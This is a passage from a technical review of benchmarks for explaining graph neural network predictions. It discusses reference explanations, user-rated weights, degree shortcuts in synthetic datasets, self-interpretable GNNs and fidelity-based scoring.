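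The differences between predicates are also hard to interpret. Explanation scores tend to be higher where the model is more accurate. The model is most accurate on hasBrother and least accurate on hasSpouse, and both explainers also have their highest and lowest max-Jaccard scores on these two predicates. That would fit Halliwell's suspicion that a poor embedding can cause a poor explanation. But hasSpouse also has the fewest kinds of explanation to match by chance, which could also lower its score, and six predicates are too few to separate the two effects. Halliwell proposes changing the model's accuracy slightly and checking how the explanations change. The benchmark could not show this because both explainers used the same fixed embeddings.

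### What the scores reveal about the formula

The precision and recall behind the F1 scores offer a way to check the formula used in the illustration:

| Predicate | Precision, GNNExplainer | Recall, GNNExplainer | Precision, ExplaiNE | Recall, ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasSpouse | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.138 | 0.221 |
| hasGrandparent | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| hasBrother | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
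| hasSister | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.194 | 0.214 |
| hasChild | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.207 |
| hasParent | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.182 | 0.222 |
| All | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.173 | 0.200 |

On hasGrandparent, precision and recall are equal for both explainers. Under the formula above, this happens when the answer and the reference have the same number of triples. Explanations of a grandparent typically have two triples, so the explainers probably returned two each time. On hasSpouse, one natural explanation is a single triple, the same marriage with the spouses swapped. If an explainer returns that triple and one other, its recall is twice its precision.

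If these are the only two cases, the average F1 must equal (2*gP* + *gR*)/3. For ExplaiNE on hasChild, this gives (0.332 + 0.207)/3 = 0.180, the published figure. The rule reproduces 13 of the 14 published F1 scores to within rounding error, and the other is off by about 0.001. The true formula is therefore probably similar, though the check doesn't reveal how Halliwell and colleagues chose among several references. Unlike the Royalty results, these figures are at least consistent with one another.

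Fixing the length of explanations at two triples would cap some scores. If an explainer finds the reversed marriage but has to add another triple, its Jaccard score against that reference is only 1/2. This may be part of why both explainers have their lowest max-Jaccard on hasSpouse, the predicate with perhaps the simplest explanation.

The same reading gives a limit on how often the explainers were exactly right about grandparents. Let *a* be the share of answers with one triple from the best-matching reference, and *b* the share with both. One correct triple gives a Jaccard score of 1/3 and a precision of 1/2, while two give 1 for both. Weights can only lower precision, so for ExplaiNE

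$$\frac{a}{3} + b = 0.145, \qquad \frac{a}{2} + b \ge 0.177$$

Together these imply that *b* is at most 0.081, so no more than about 8% of ExplaiNE's answers would have been complete. For GNNExplainer the limit is about 5%. Most of the credit on this predicate would therefore come from answers that give only half of an explanation. This is unsurprising for ExplaiNE, which, according to Gandon and colleagues, assumes that one neighbour of the prediction can explain it.

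### Did the ratings matter?

ExplaiNE comes first with or without the ratings, since it also wins on max-Jaccard, which ignores them. But the ratings did lower some scores. An answer's precision can't be below its Jaccard score, so GNNExplainer's precision on hasParent would be at least 0.120 without weights. With weights it is 0.091, so by the formula above, the ratings lowered it by at least 24%. The published results don't include generalized F1 with every weight set to 1, which would show the effect of the ratings directly.

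Halliwell and colleagues also found that neither explainer consistently returned the explanations with the highest user scores. Instead, both tended to return explanations with the most common scores. Gandon and colleagues add that when the explainers' output pointed to a lower-rated explanation, it matched that explanation only partly.

This finding is not very surprising, because neither explainer has access to the ratings and so could not have used them to choose a reference. An explainer that picked references at random would also return the most common ratings most often. In the illustration, the four supports have ratings of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so a random choice gives 0.6 half the time. Showing a real tendency would require comparing the ratings of the returned explanations with those of all the references available for the same predictions.

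A tendency above that level may not be the explainer's fault. If a rule matches often in the training data, the model has more opportunity to learn it, and a faithful explainer would then return it often. A low average rating could mean that the explainer chose badly or that the model learned patterns people find unintuitive, and the weighted score alone isn't enough to determine which.

### What 41 averages can represent

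The ratings apply to rules, so every explanation produced by the same rule gets the same weight. But how convincing an explanation is can depend on the people in it. For example, one rule explains that B is A's brother because they share a parent, which leaves out B's gender. Most readers will infer that B is male if he is called Louis, but they will probably guess wrong if he is Anne de Montmorency, a sixteenth-century constable of France.

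It is also not entirely clear what the ratings measure. Halliwell writes that people scored how intuitive an explanation was, while *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* describes the scores as based on people's understanding of it. If one respondent gave "they share a parent" a high score for clarity and another gave it a low score for leaving out B's gender, the average would reflect neither opinion.

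With 42 respondents, small differences between weights are unreliable even if everyone interprets the question the same way. Suppose individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 42 ratings then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, so a rule with a weight of 0.6 might belong anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. This precision is enough to separate a clearly good explanation from a clearly bad one, but not to rank nine kinds of explanation for the same predicate.

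Agreement can be poor even with careful instructions. In *Evaluating Semantic Web Service Matchmaking Effectiveness Based on Graded Relevance*, Küster and König-Ries had one expert and two volunteers judge how well web services matched a set of requests. The three did not agree well, despite having guidelines and seven defined levels of relevance. Matching web services is harder than following a family tree, so agreement may have been better in the survey. But Küster and König-Ries warn that vague levels such as "somewhat relevant" are difficult to judge objectively, and the same could be true of "intuitive".

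They also point out that their levels have no single order from worst to best. Whether a definite partial match is better than a possible full match depends on the user's purpose. Explanations involve a similar choice between a short, familiar reason with a gap and a complete one that is harder to follow, and using a single weight imposes the same choice on every user.

Halliwell chose family relations because they require no prior knowledge, so almost anyone can check that a parent's parent is a grandparent. This makes the survey easier but limits how far its results apply to other subjects. If the prediction is that a drug causes a side effect, a pharmacologist might accept an explanation that a layperson finds unintuitive, so the weights would depend on whom the researchers asked. An unfamiliar explanation may also be the most useful one, for instance if it shows that the model relies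 on an error in the data. Barile and colleagues, who reuse the ratings to check whether a language model can stand in for users, add that a benchmark built by hand scales poorly.

### When the best explanation isn't there

Even a perfect explainer can't always get a high weighted score, because the highest score it can reach depends on which supports the graph contains. In the illustration, the best possible score is 1 because the graph contains {a1, b1}. Without the two hasParent triples, only {a2, b2} would remain, and the best possible score would be 0.4. Suppose 60% of the predictions have all four supports and 40% have only {a2, b2}. An explainer that always returned the highest-rated support available would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

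An average of 0.76 is therefore a perfect score on this dataset, but on one with all the hasParent triples it would mean the explainer had missed something. Scores for different predicates are also not directly comparable if their explanations have different ratings. Dividing each score by the highest weight in that prediction's reference set would correct for this. An explainer would then lose points only for choosing a less intuitive explanation when a more intuitive one was available, which seems closer to Halliwell and colleagues' purpose.

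### Asking people about the answers themselves

Researchers can avoid rating rules by asking people to judge what the explainers return. *KGExplainer* (2024), a paper on an explainer that returns connected subgraphs, did this for 20 predicted links from a dataset of family relations. Graduate students, PhD students and professors saw four explanations of each link without the names of the methods. One explanation came from KGExplainer, two from methods that return paths, and one from Kelpie, which returns individual facts. At least three people judged each link. They chose KGExplainer's explanation in 65 of 78 cases (83%), compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

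Respondents in this survey judged actual explanations, so the survey avoids the problem of giving every instance of a rule the same rating. However, they had to choose the answer that best explained why the model predicted the link, and they couldn't know this because they saw only the explanations and the predicted link, not how the model behaved. Their answers are good evidence that people prefer KGExplainer's subgraphs to the alternatives, but not that the subgraphs describe the model better. People may prefer them because a connected subgraph shows more of the family than a single fact or path.

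### Letting users choose among faithful explanations

Benchmarks still have reason to consider what people find intuitive. An explanation that its reader can't follow is of little use to them, however accurately it describes the model. Kekäläinen and Järvelin's argument also applies here: if there are many valid results and the user will look at only one or two, it matters which ones they see.

The case for weighting is strongest when the model can use several supports. Suppose it would predict that C is a grandparent from any of the four supports in the family example. Each support is then a faithful account of what is enough for the prediction, so faithfulness gives no reason to choose between them. If readers prefer {a1, b1}, an explainer that returns it serves them better without misrepresenting the model.

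The conflict with faithfulness arises because the weighted score considers all the valid supports, including those the model doesn't use. One could instead restrict it to the set *U* of references that the model does use, and divide by the highest weight in that set:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{\max_{R \in U} \; w_R \cdot F1(A, R)}{\max_{R \in U} \; w_R}$$

If the model uses only {a2, b2}, the faithful answer now scores 1 and {a1, b1} scores 0. If the model can use all four supports, {a1, b1} scores 1 and {a2, b2} scores 0.4. The ratings then affect only the choice among explanations that are true of the model. Finding *U* is difficult because it requires experiments on the model. *U* may also be empty if the model relies on something that none of the references contain.

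## When the model relies on evidence outside the references

A reference set can list every way in which the labelling rule yields a label and still miss the evidence a model uses, because the model may have learned another rule. Agarwal and colleagues call it incorrect to evaluate an explainer against a reference that the model does not rely on. Whether a score is fair depends on two facts, and the benchmark checks only one of them:

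| Is the answer in the reference set? | Does the model rely on it? | Score | Is the score fair to the explainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| yes | no | 1 | no, it rewards an unfaithful answer |
| no | yes | 0 | no, it penalises a faithful answer |
| no | no | 0 | yes |

The zeros assume that the answer shares nothing with any reference.

Suppose a benchmark lists all four family supports for each grandparent, and a model predicts 70 out of 100 grandparents from those supports and the other 30 from a godparent triple. An explainer that is always faithful averages 0.7, while a reasoner that always returns a family support, without using the model, averages 1. The faithful explainer falls 0.3 short because the model used the godparent triple for 30 predictions, not because the explainer made errors.

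Adding the godparent triple to the references would raise the faithful explainer's score to 1, but an explainer could then also get full marks on the other 70 predictions by returning that triple.

Evidence like the godparent triple is often called a shortcut. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts as edges, nodes and features that correlate with the label but do not cause it. In its method, users look for shortcuts in a model's explanations and give feedback that helps remove them. This works only if the explainer reports the shortcut, but a benchmark would give that explanation a score of zero.

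### A house has one more edge than a cycle

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a mismatch of this kind in standard synthetic data. They used four datasets in which each graph belongs to one of two classes:

- BA2Motif: a random base graph with a house attached, or with a cycle of five nodes.
- BA2grid: a base graph with a 3×3 grid attached, or nothing.
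- GridHouse: a base graph with both a grid and a house, or only one of them.
- HouseColors: a base graph with at least one green house, or at least one blue house.

On each dataset, they trained a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GraphConv network (GC) and a graph echo state network (GESN). GIN and GC stack several trained layers. GESN applies one untrained layer repeatedly until the node vectors settle, and only its final classifier is trained. The best model of each type classified every graph correctly, including the test graphs.

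Fontanesi and colleagues then ran explainers on these models and computed the AUROC against the planted motifs. Two explainers matter here. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the output along a path from an empty input to the real one. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses the fact that these models add up their node vectors before classifying, which makes the score for class *y* a sum over nodes:

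$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_v \theta_y h_v$$

Here $h_v$ is the final vector of node *v* and $\theta_y$ contains the classifier's weights for the class. CAM returns each node's term in the sum.

On three of the datasets, GESN's explanations matched the motifs worse than those of GIN and GC under both explainers. Fontanesi and colleagues looked at the explanations by hand and traced the gap to the average degree, meaning the average number of edges per node:

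| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

In the first three datasets the ranges don't overlap, so a model can classify every graph by comparing the average degree with a threshold. The BA2Motif figures match a base graph of 20 nodes and 19 edges, plus a motif of 5 nodes and one edge to attach it. A cycle has 5 edges and a house has 6, so the whole graph has 25 nodes, 25 or 26 edges, and an average degree of 2 or 2.08. A model can therefore separate the two classes by counting edges, without recognising a house.

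This gave Fontanesi and colleagues a second reference: the nodes with a degree of at least 3, which pull the average towards class 1. (Their paper has "greater than 3", but their follow-up uses 3 or more, which fits the reasoning better.) The scores on BA2Motif changed sharply:

| Model | Explainer | AUROC against the motif | AUROC against high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.0 |
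| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |

CAM would appear to work fairly well on GIN and poorly on GESN if a benchmark used only the motif as its reference, and the opposite if it used only the high-degree nodes. Fontanesi and colleagues warn that an explainer may do badly on some architectures simply because the benchmark's reference isn't what the model learned.

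HouseColors serves as a rough control because degree can't separate its classes. On this dataset, every model scores at least 0.947 against the motif under both explainers. The comparison is confounded, though, because HouseColors is also the only dataset with informative node features.

### How far the second reference can be trusted

Fontanesi and colleagues chose the second reference after seeing the explanations it was meant to fit, so GESN's perfect scores on it are less impressive than they would be for a reference fixed in advance. The reasoning is also partly circular. They use an explainer's output to infer what a model learned, but a benchmark is supposed to establish whether that output can be trusted.

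On GridHouse, integrated gradients scores 0.987 for GESN and 1.0 for both GIN and GC against the high-degree nodes, which suggests that all three models rely on degree. CAM scores 1.0 for GESN but only 0.847 for GIN and 0.9 for GC, and it scores higher for those two models against the motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues blame the gradient, because when all nodes have the same meaningless feature, the nodes with the most edges have the most influence on the output. Integrated gradients may therefore point to high-degree nodes whatever the model has learned.

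Their overall conclusion, that GESN relies more on degree while GIN and GC rely more on motifs, also oversimplifies their results. In their table, the explanations for GC on BA2Motif match the high-degree nodes better than the motif under both explainers.

They dropped GNNExplainer from the analysis because most of its scores against the motifs were close to those of random weights. Its score for GESN on BA2Motif was 0.367. But by their own account the motif is the wrong reference for GESN, and they report no GNNExplainer scores against the high-degree nodes. GNNExplainer may well be unreliable on these datasets, but a low score against the motif is poor evidence of that for GESN.

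The follow-up by the same team, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, provides better evidence. Fontanesi and colleagues trained many versions of each network with one to five layers, kept those with a cross-validated accuracy above 90%, and explained them with CAM. They also added principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA), a network whose layers receive each node's degree directly. The averages on BA2Motif were:

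| Model and reference | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GIN, degree | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GC, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GC, degree | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PNA, motif | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PNA, degree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

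For the one-layer networks, we don't need an explainer to know what they use. If every node has the feature 1, a GIN layer computes

$$h_v = \text{MLP}(1 + \epsilon + d_v)$$

where $d_v$ is the node's degree, ε is a constant and MLP is a small neural network. The node's vector depends on its degree and nothing else. A one-layer GIN therefore can't tell a house from any other arrangement of nodes with the same degrees, yet it classifies the graphs well. This removes most of the circularity, because the architecture settles what the evidence is.

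CAM reports the one-layer GIN's reasoning correctly but scores 0.78 against the motif, compared with 0.96 on the five-layer GIN. The explainer is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.18 comes from the model, but the benchmark would unfairly count it as an improvement in the explainer.

A score of 0.78 is also well above the 0.5 of a random ranking, although the model never detects a house. This is because house nodes tend to have more edges than other nodes, so the two references overlap. Someone who compared 0.78 only with the random baseline would probably conclude that the model had partly learned the motif. GESN's 0.78 in the follow-up is the score we would expect if it relied only on degree.

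Models with the same architecture and number of layers can still rely on different evidence. Among two-layer GINs on BA2Motif, those with small weights matched the high-degree nodes better, while those with large weights matched the motif better. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to training runs reaching different solutions. Their models also differed in settings that affect the size of the weights, such as width and weight decay, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of chance in training. It still shows that one reference per architecture isn't enough.

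### When part of the house is enough

In the data of Fontanesi and colleagues, the model can ignore the planted motif altogether. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found a milder mismatch in BA-Shapes, a dataset that Ying and colleagues introduced. It combines a base graph of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped motifs and some random extra edges. The model classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as not in a house.

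Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a three-layer graph network different parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its output,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class *c*. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. If the house is the reason for the prediction, showing the model only the house should leave it about as certain as possible. They compared the house with two trivial explanations, the whole receptive field (everything that can affect the prediction) and the target node alone:

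| Part shown to the model | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues correctly conclude that the house isn't consistently better than the trivial explanations, but the exception is small. The house has the lowest entropy for top and bottom nodes, and for shoulder nodes its entropy is only 0.03 higher than the receptive field's. The result for top nodes is more informative, because there the house barely improves on giving the model a single node. With four classes the entropy can't exceed 2 bits, or 1.39 with natural logarithms, so this model's predictions were uncertain even when it had the full input.

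Himmelhuber and colleagues' test of smaller motifs is more convincing. For left shoulder nodes, the house led to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so did the roof triangle and the square below it, with similarly low entropy. They checked the predictions as well as the entropy because a model can be confident in the wrong class. The triangle and the square are therefore closer to supports than the house is, yet an explainer loses points for returning either.

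GNNExplainer's results for top nodes show the opposite error, in which a bad explanation gets a good score. Its AUROC against the house was 0.98, partly because nearly all edges lie outside the house and are easy to rank low. Himmelhuber and colleagues kept its six highest-ranked edges, the same number as in the house, and these included 65% of the house's edges on average. Given only these six edges, the model changed its prediction for 66% of the top nodes.

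One proposal is to replace the planted motif with the result of a motif search. For a given model and class, the search tests several candidate motifs around the target node, computes the entropy and accuracy for each, and uses the best as the reference. Unlike the rule-based lists, this makes the reference depend on the model. However, it requires extra work for every new model and can only find motifs that someone included among the candidates.

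Himmelhuber and colleagues want the motif with the lowest entropy to be the most compact one too, but these two criteria can conflict. For example, for shoulder nodes the whole receptive field has a lower entropy than the house. A workable rule would need a tolerance, such as choosing the smallest motifs whose entropy is within 0.05 of the lowest.

Choosing a single motif also brings back the problem that multiple references were meant to solve. The triangle and the square share only the edge between the shoulders and have six edges in total. If the search picks the triangle, an explainer that returns the square scores 1/6, although it scored 4/6 against the house. The search should keep every motif that passes and score the explanation against the one it matches best.

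A planted motif can be a good reference. *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures how informative reference edges are to a model, and found that these edges were crucial for correct predictions on its datasets.

### Pulling the model towards the references

Instead of fitting the references to the model, one can fit the model to the references. Halliwell and colleagues tried this for link prediction in *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2022). They added a penalty to the RGCN's training loss that grows when a node's embedding is far from the embeddings of the nodes in its reference explanation. A simple penalty of this kind would be

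$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{link}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in R(i)} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of node *i*, *R(i)* is the set of nodes in its reference explanations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the graph explains Marie's grandparent Anne through her parent Louis, training pulls Marie, Louis and Anne together.

With the penalty, existing post-hoc explainers scored higher against the references, while the model's predictions got worse.

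This bears on a question Halliwell's thesis summary left open, whether the explainer or the embedding is at fault for a bad explanation. If changing only the model raises the explainers' scores, at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the model. A low score on the Royalty datasets or FrenchRoyalty-200k therefore isn't enough to show that an explainer is bad. But the higher scores wouldn't show that the explainers are good either, because they could have missed the model's real evidence both before and after the change.

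The gain may have come from the model starting to rely on the reference triples, as intended. Or the penalty may have made the reference nodes easier to find by bringing their embeddings close together, without changing what the predictions depend on. The penalty applies to nodes and not relations, so (Marie, hasParent, Louis) and (Marie, hasSpouse, Louis) would both pull the embeddings of Marie and Louis together. Removing the reference triples and checking whether predictions get worse by more than they did before the penalty was added would help to distinguish these explanations.

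The drop in predictive performance is just as ambiguous. The unconstrained RGCN may have relied on useful evidence outside the references that the penalty then kept it from using. But pulling embeddings together also makes people harder to tell apart, which would hurt predictions even if the references were the best evidence available. In either case, training a model to do well on an explanation benchmark may make its predictions worse.

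Comparing explainers on one fixed model doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking can still be wrong. If the model relied on the godparent triple alone, a faithful explainer would score 0 against the family supports, while the reasoner that doesn't use the model would score 1. A safer comparison would use models whose evidence is known from their construction, such as the one-layer GIN or a hand-coded model that applies only the grandparent rule.

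### Networks that supply their own explanations

One might hope to avoid the mismatch by building the explanation into the model. A self-interpretable graph network has two parts: an extractor that selects a subgraph, and a classifier that predicts the label from that subgraph. One common way to train it is to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \beta\,\frac{|G_s|}{|G|}$$

where $|G_s|$ is the total weight of the selected edges, $|G|$ is the number of edges in the graph and β controls how strongly training favours short explanations. Because the prediction is made from the subgraph, many researchers consider these explanations more trustworthy than post-hoc ones.

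Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that a self-interpretable GNN's explanations vary when it is retrained on the same data with a different random seed. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the network selects more than it needs when the pressure towards short explanations is weak. Suppose six edges are enough and each of two trained networks selects ten. If both include those six but have no extra edges in common, their explanations share 6 edges out of 14, a Jaccard score of 0.43, even though the networks agree on all the edges needed for the prediction.

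Raising β does not fully solve the problem, because large values can reduce accuracy. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on BA2Motif with one such network. Accuracy stayed around 95 to 97% at low values of β, then fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1.

The 2025 paper instead recommends an ensemble of several trained networks. Averaging their edge weights keeps the six necessary edges near 1 and lowers the weights of the extra edges, since each extra edge appears in only some of the networks. This works when the networks share a core. If half of them rely on hasParent triples and half on hasChild triples, the average gives every triple a weight of about 0.5 and describes none of the networks.

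Redundant explanations at least contain the evidence. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, showed that a self-interpretable network can be perfectly accurate while its explanation has nothing to do with how it infers the label. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if there are more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The network can work as follows:

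1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier predicts positive when it receives violet and negative when it receives green.

The predictions are always right, but each explanation is a single irrelevant node, because the extractor classifies the graph itself and uses its choice of node to signal the class to the classifier. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy this way if the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections and each class has a corresponding node that appears in every graph.

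This also happens in ordinary training. On a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, a design called SMGNN had an average accuracy of 86.8%, but its explanations highlighted the background instead of the digit, with an AUROC of 0.43 against the digits. Another design, GSAT, highlighted the digits and had an AUROC of 0.83. Azzolin and colleagues tuned the networks to encourage short explanations, so although weak pressure to keep explanations short produces redundant ones, strong pressure can make them irrelevant.

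Comparison with the reference exposed the problem in SMGNN, but it can't be relied on to do so. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained networks to output explanations close to the human-defined references while also using attributes that the explanations left out. These explanations score well even though they omit part of the evidence the network uses. Someone could train a model this way to hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

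It also does not always help to feed the explanation back into the network and check that it selects the same parts again, a property that *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) links to faithfulness. Given only the green node, the network in the example counts no red and no blue nodes, so it selects green again and passes the check.

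### What carries over to post-hoc explainers

The colour code depends on training the extractor and the classifier together, so that green and violet come to mean the same thing to both. A post-hoc explainer such as GNNExplainer can't develop a code this way, because it works on a finished model that can't adapt to the explainer's output. The results on self-interpretable networks therefore don't show how often post-hoc explainers fail. But the point about references applies to both, since the overlap is calculated from the answer and the reference alone.

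Post-hoc explainers also vary between runs. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ran GNNExplainer five times on the synthetic dataset Tree-Grid and compared the six highest-ranked edges. The average distance between runs was 4.39. If the distance counts edges that appear in only one of two explanations, roughly two of the six edges differed between runs. PGExplainer varied less, with an average distance of 1.38. Adding a term that keeps the model's internal vectors for the explanation close to those for the original graph lowered the distance to 2.21 for GNNExplainer and 0.13 for PGExplainer.

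Retraining a self-interpretable network produces a new model, which may have learned to use other evidence, so two different explanations can both be faithful. GNNExplainer's explanations varied for a different reason, which is that its mask starts from random values. When a prediction has several supports, this variation is not necessarily a sign of spurious explanations, though the paper treats it as one. If a model can use all four family supports and an explainer picks one at random in each run, the explanations from two runs have an average Jaccard score of only 0.42, even though all of them are correct. Forcing such an explainer to be consistent would make it repeat one support without making it any more faithful. Telling harmless variation from error requires giving the model each explanation separately and checking whether it still makes the prediction.

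## Scoring by removing or keeping parts of the graph

A benchmark can score explanations without a list of valid ones by changing the graph and running the model again. If an explanation contains what the model relies on, the prediction should stay the same when only the explanation is kept and change when the explanation is removed. An explainer that correctly returns the godparent triple can then get full marks, even though that triple is in no reference set.

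### Two tests and the scores built on them

Let $f(G)$ be the class the model predicts from the graph *G*, and let *S* be the explanation. The sufficiency test keeps only the explanation, and *S* passes if $f(S) = f(G)$. The necessity test removes the explanation, and *S* passes if $f(G \setminus S) \neq f(G)$, where $G \setminus S$ is the graph without *S*. For *N* predictions, *GraphFramEx* turns the tests into two fidelity measures:

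$$\text{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(S_i) = f(G_i)\right], \qquad \text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G_i \setminus S_i) = f(G_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first measure is the share of explanations that fail the sufficiency test, so lower is better. The second is the share that pass the necessity test, so higher is better. Some papers instead measure how much the predicted probability changes. *GraphFramEx* also has a version that uses the true label instead of the model's prediction, for users who want to understand the data rather than the model.

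Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, use the same two shares under names from causal inference. Their probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 − fid<sub>−</sub>, and their probability of necessity (PN) is fid<sub>+</sub>. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, and *GraphFramEx* does the same with adjustable weights in its characterization score:

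$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}, \qquad \text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, the two formulas give the same number.

Tan and colleagues argue for combining the tests with the example of a molecule that causes mutations because it contains nitrobenzene. An explainer that looks only for a sufficient set can return the nitrobenzene along with superfluous edges from other carbon rings. An explainer that looks only for a necessary set can return three edges that break up the nitrobenzene but don't describe it. They compared both kinds of explainer with their own, CF², which looks for a set that passes both tests. On a selection of molecules from MUTAG, the results in percent were:

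| Explainer | What it looks for | PS | PN | Combined | Edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | a sufficient set | 97.4 | 71.8 | 82.7 | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | a necessary set | 7.5 | 96.3 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| CF² | both | 100.0 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 15.0 |

Each explainer does well on the test it optimises, so CF²'s first place is expected. One published comparison also contains an error. Tan and colleagues report a combined score of 72.8 for GNNExplainer's word-feature explanations on CiteSeer, a citation network, but its PN of 71.6 and PS of 99.5 give 83.3, almost the same as CF²'s 83.6.

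The combined score has better evidence in its favor from the three datasets that had references. On all three, it ranked four explainers in the same order as F1 against the references, a match that would happen by chance on one dataset only 1 time in 24. But two of these datasets have planted motifs, and for the third, Tan and colleagues kept only molecules whose label matched the presence or absence of nitrobenzene. The agreement therefore comes from data where one known pattern decides the class.

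### Redundancy survives the change of score

A model that computes the grandparent rule exactly predicts (A, hasGrandparent, C) if and only if the graph contains (a1 or a2) and (b1 or b2). As before, the graph has these four triples and six irrelevant ones. The last column gives the combined score of an explainer that always returns that kind of answer.

| Answer | Sufficiency test | Necessity test | Combined score |
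|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} or any other support | pass | fail | 0 |
| {a1, a2} or {b1, b2} | fail | pass | 0 |
| {a1, a2, b1} | pass | pass | 1 |
| {a1, a2, b1, b2} | pass | pass | 1 |
| All ten triples | pass | pass | 1 |

Every support fails the necessity test for the reason Faber and colleagues gave: removing it leaves another one. The pair {a1, a2} passes that test, because nothing connects A to P without it, but it fails the sufficiency test, because on its own it establishes nothing about C. The smallest sets that pass both tests have three triples, two for one family tie and one for the other. There are four such sets, so the prediction still has several equally good explanations. None of the four supports gets a combined score of 1, whereas one of them scored 1 against a single reference.

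The problem here comes from requiring one set to be both sufficient and necessary, not from either test. *GraphFramEx* notes that a prediction can have several sufficient explanations, but still recommends that explainers aim for sets with both properties. When the evidence is redundant, such a set must contain a support plus other parts of the graph.

The combined score also does not limit the explanation's size. The whole graph always passes the sufficiency test, and it passes the necessity test whenever the model would predict something else from an empty graph. A benchmark therefore has to cap the number of edges. *GraphFramEx* sets the cap at 10 for its main ranking, which would let every explainer return the whole graph in the example.

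An explainer's score depends on how common redundancy is in the data. Suppose 60% of the predictions in a dataset have a single support and 40% have four. An explainer that always returns exactly one support has a PS of 1 and a PN of 0.6, for a combined score of 0.75. On data without redundancy, the same explainer would score 1.

Averaging PS and PN separately before combining them causes another problem. If every prediction has four supports, an explainer that returns {a1, b1} half the time and {a1, a2} the other half has a PS and a PN of 0.5, so its combined score is also 0.5. None of its answers passes both tests, and half are insufficient. An explainer that always returns a valid support scores 0.

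A test that follows the definition of a support would avoid these problems. It would keep only the explanation, check that the model still makes the prediction, and then check that the prediction fails when any single triple is missing:

$$f(S) = f(G) \quad \text{and} \quad f(S \setminus \{t\}) \neq f(G) \ \text{ for every } t \in S$$

All four supports pass this test, and every other answer in the table fails. The test takes one run of the model for the explanation and one for each triple in it. For a model in which extra triples can count against a prediction, the test would also have to check smaller subsets.

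The published fidelity scores are close to what redundancy would produce. On ten real datasets, most explainers in *GraphFramEx* returned sufficient explanations, but only three had a fid<sub>+</sub> above 0.6 in any of its four settings. These were saliency, occlusion and a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from the target node. The baseline doesn't use the model. It may score well because removing the nearest edges cuts the node off from the rest of the graph.

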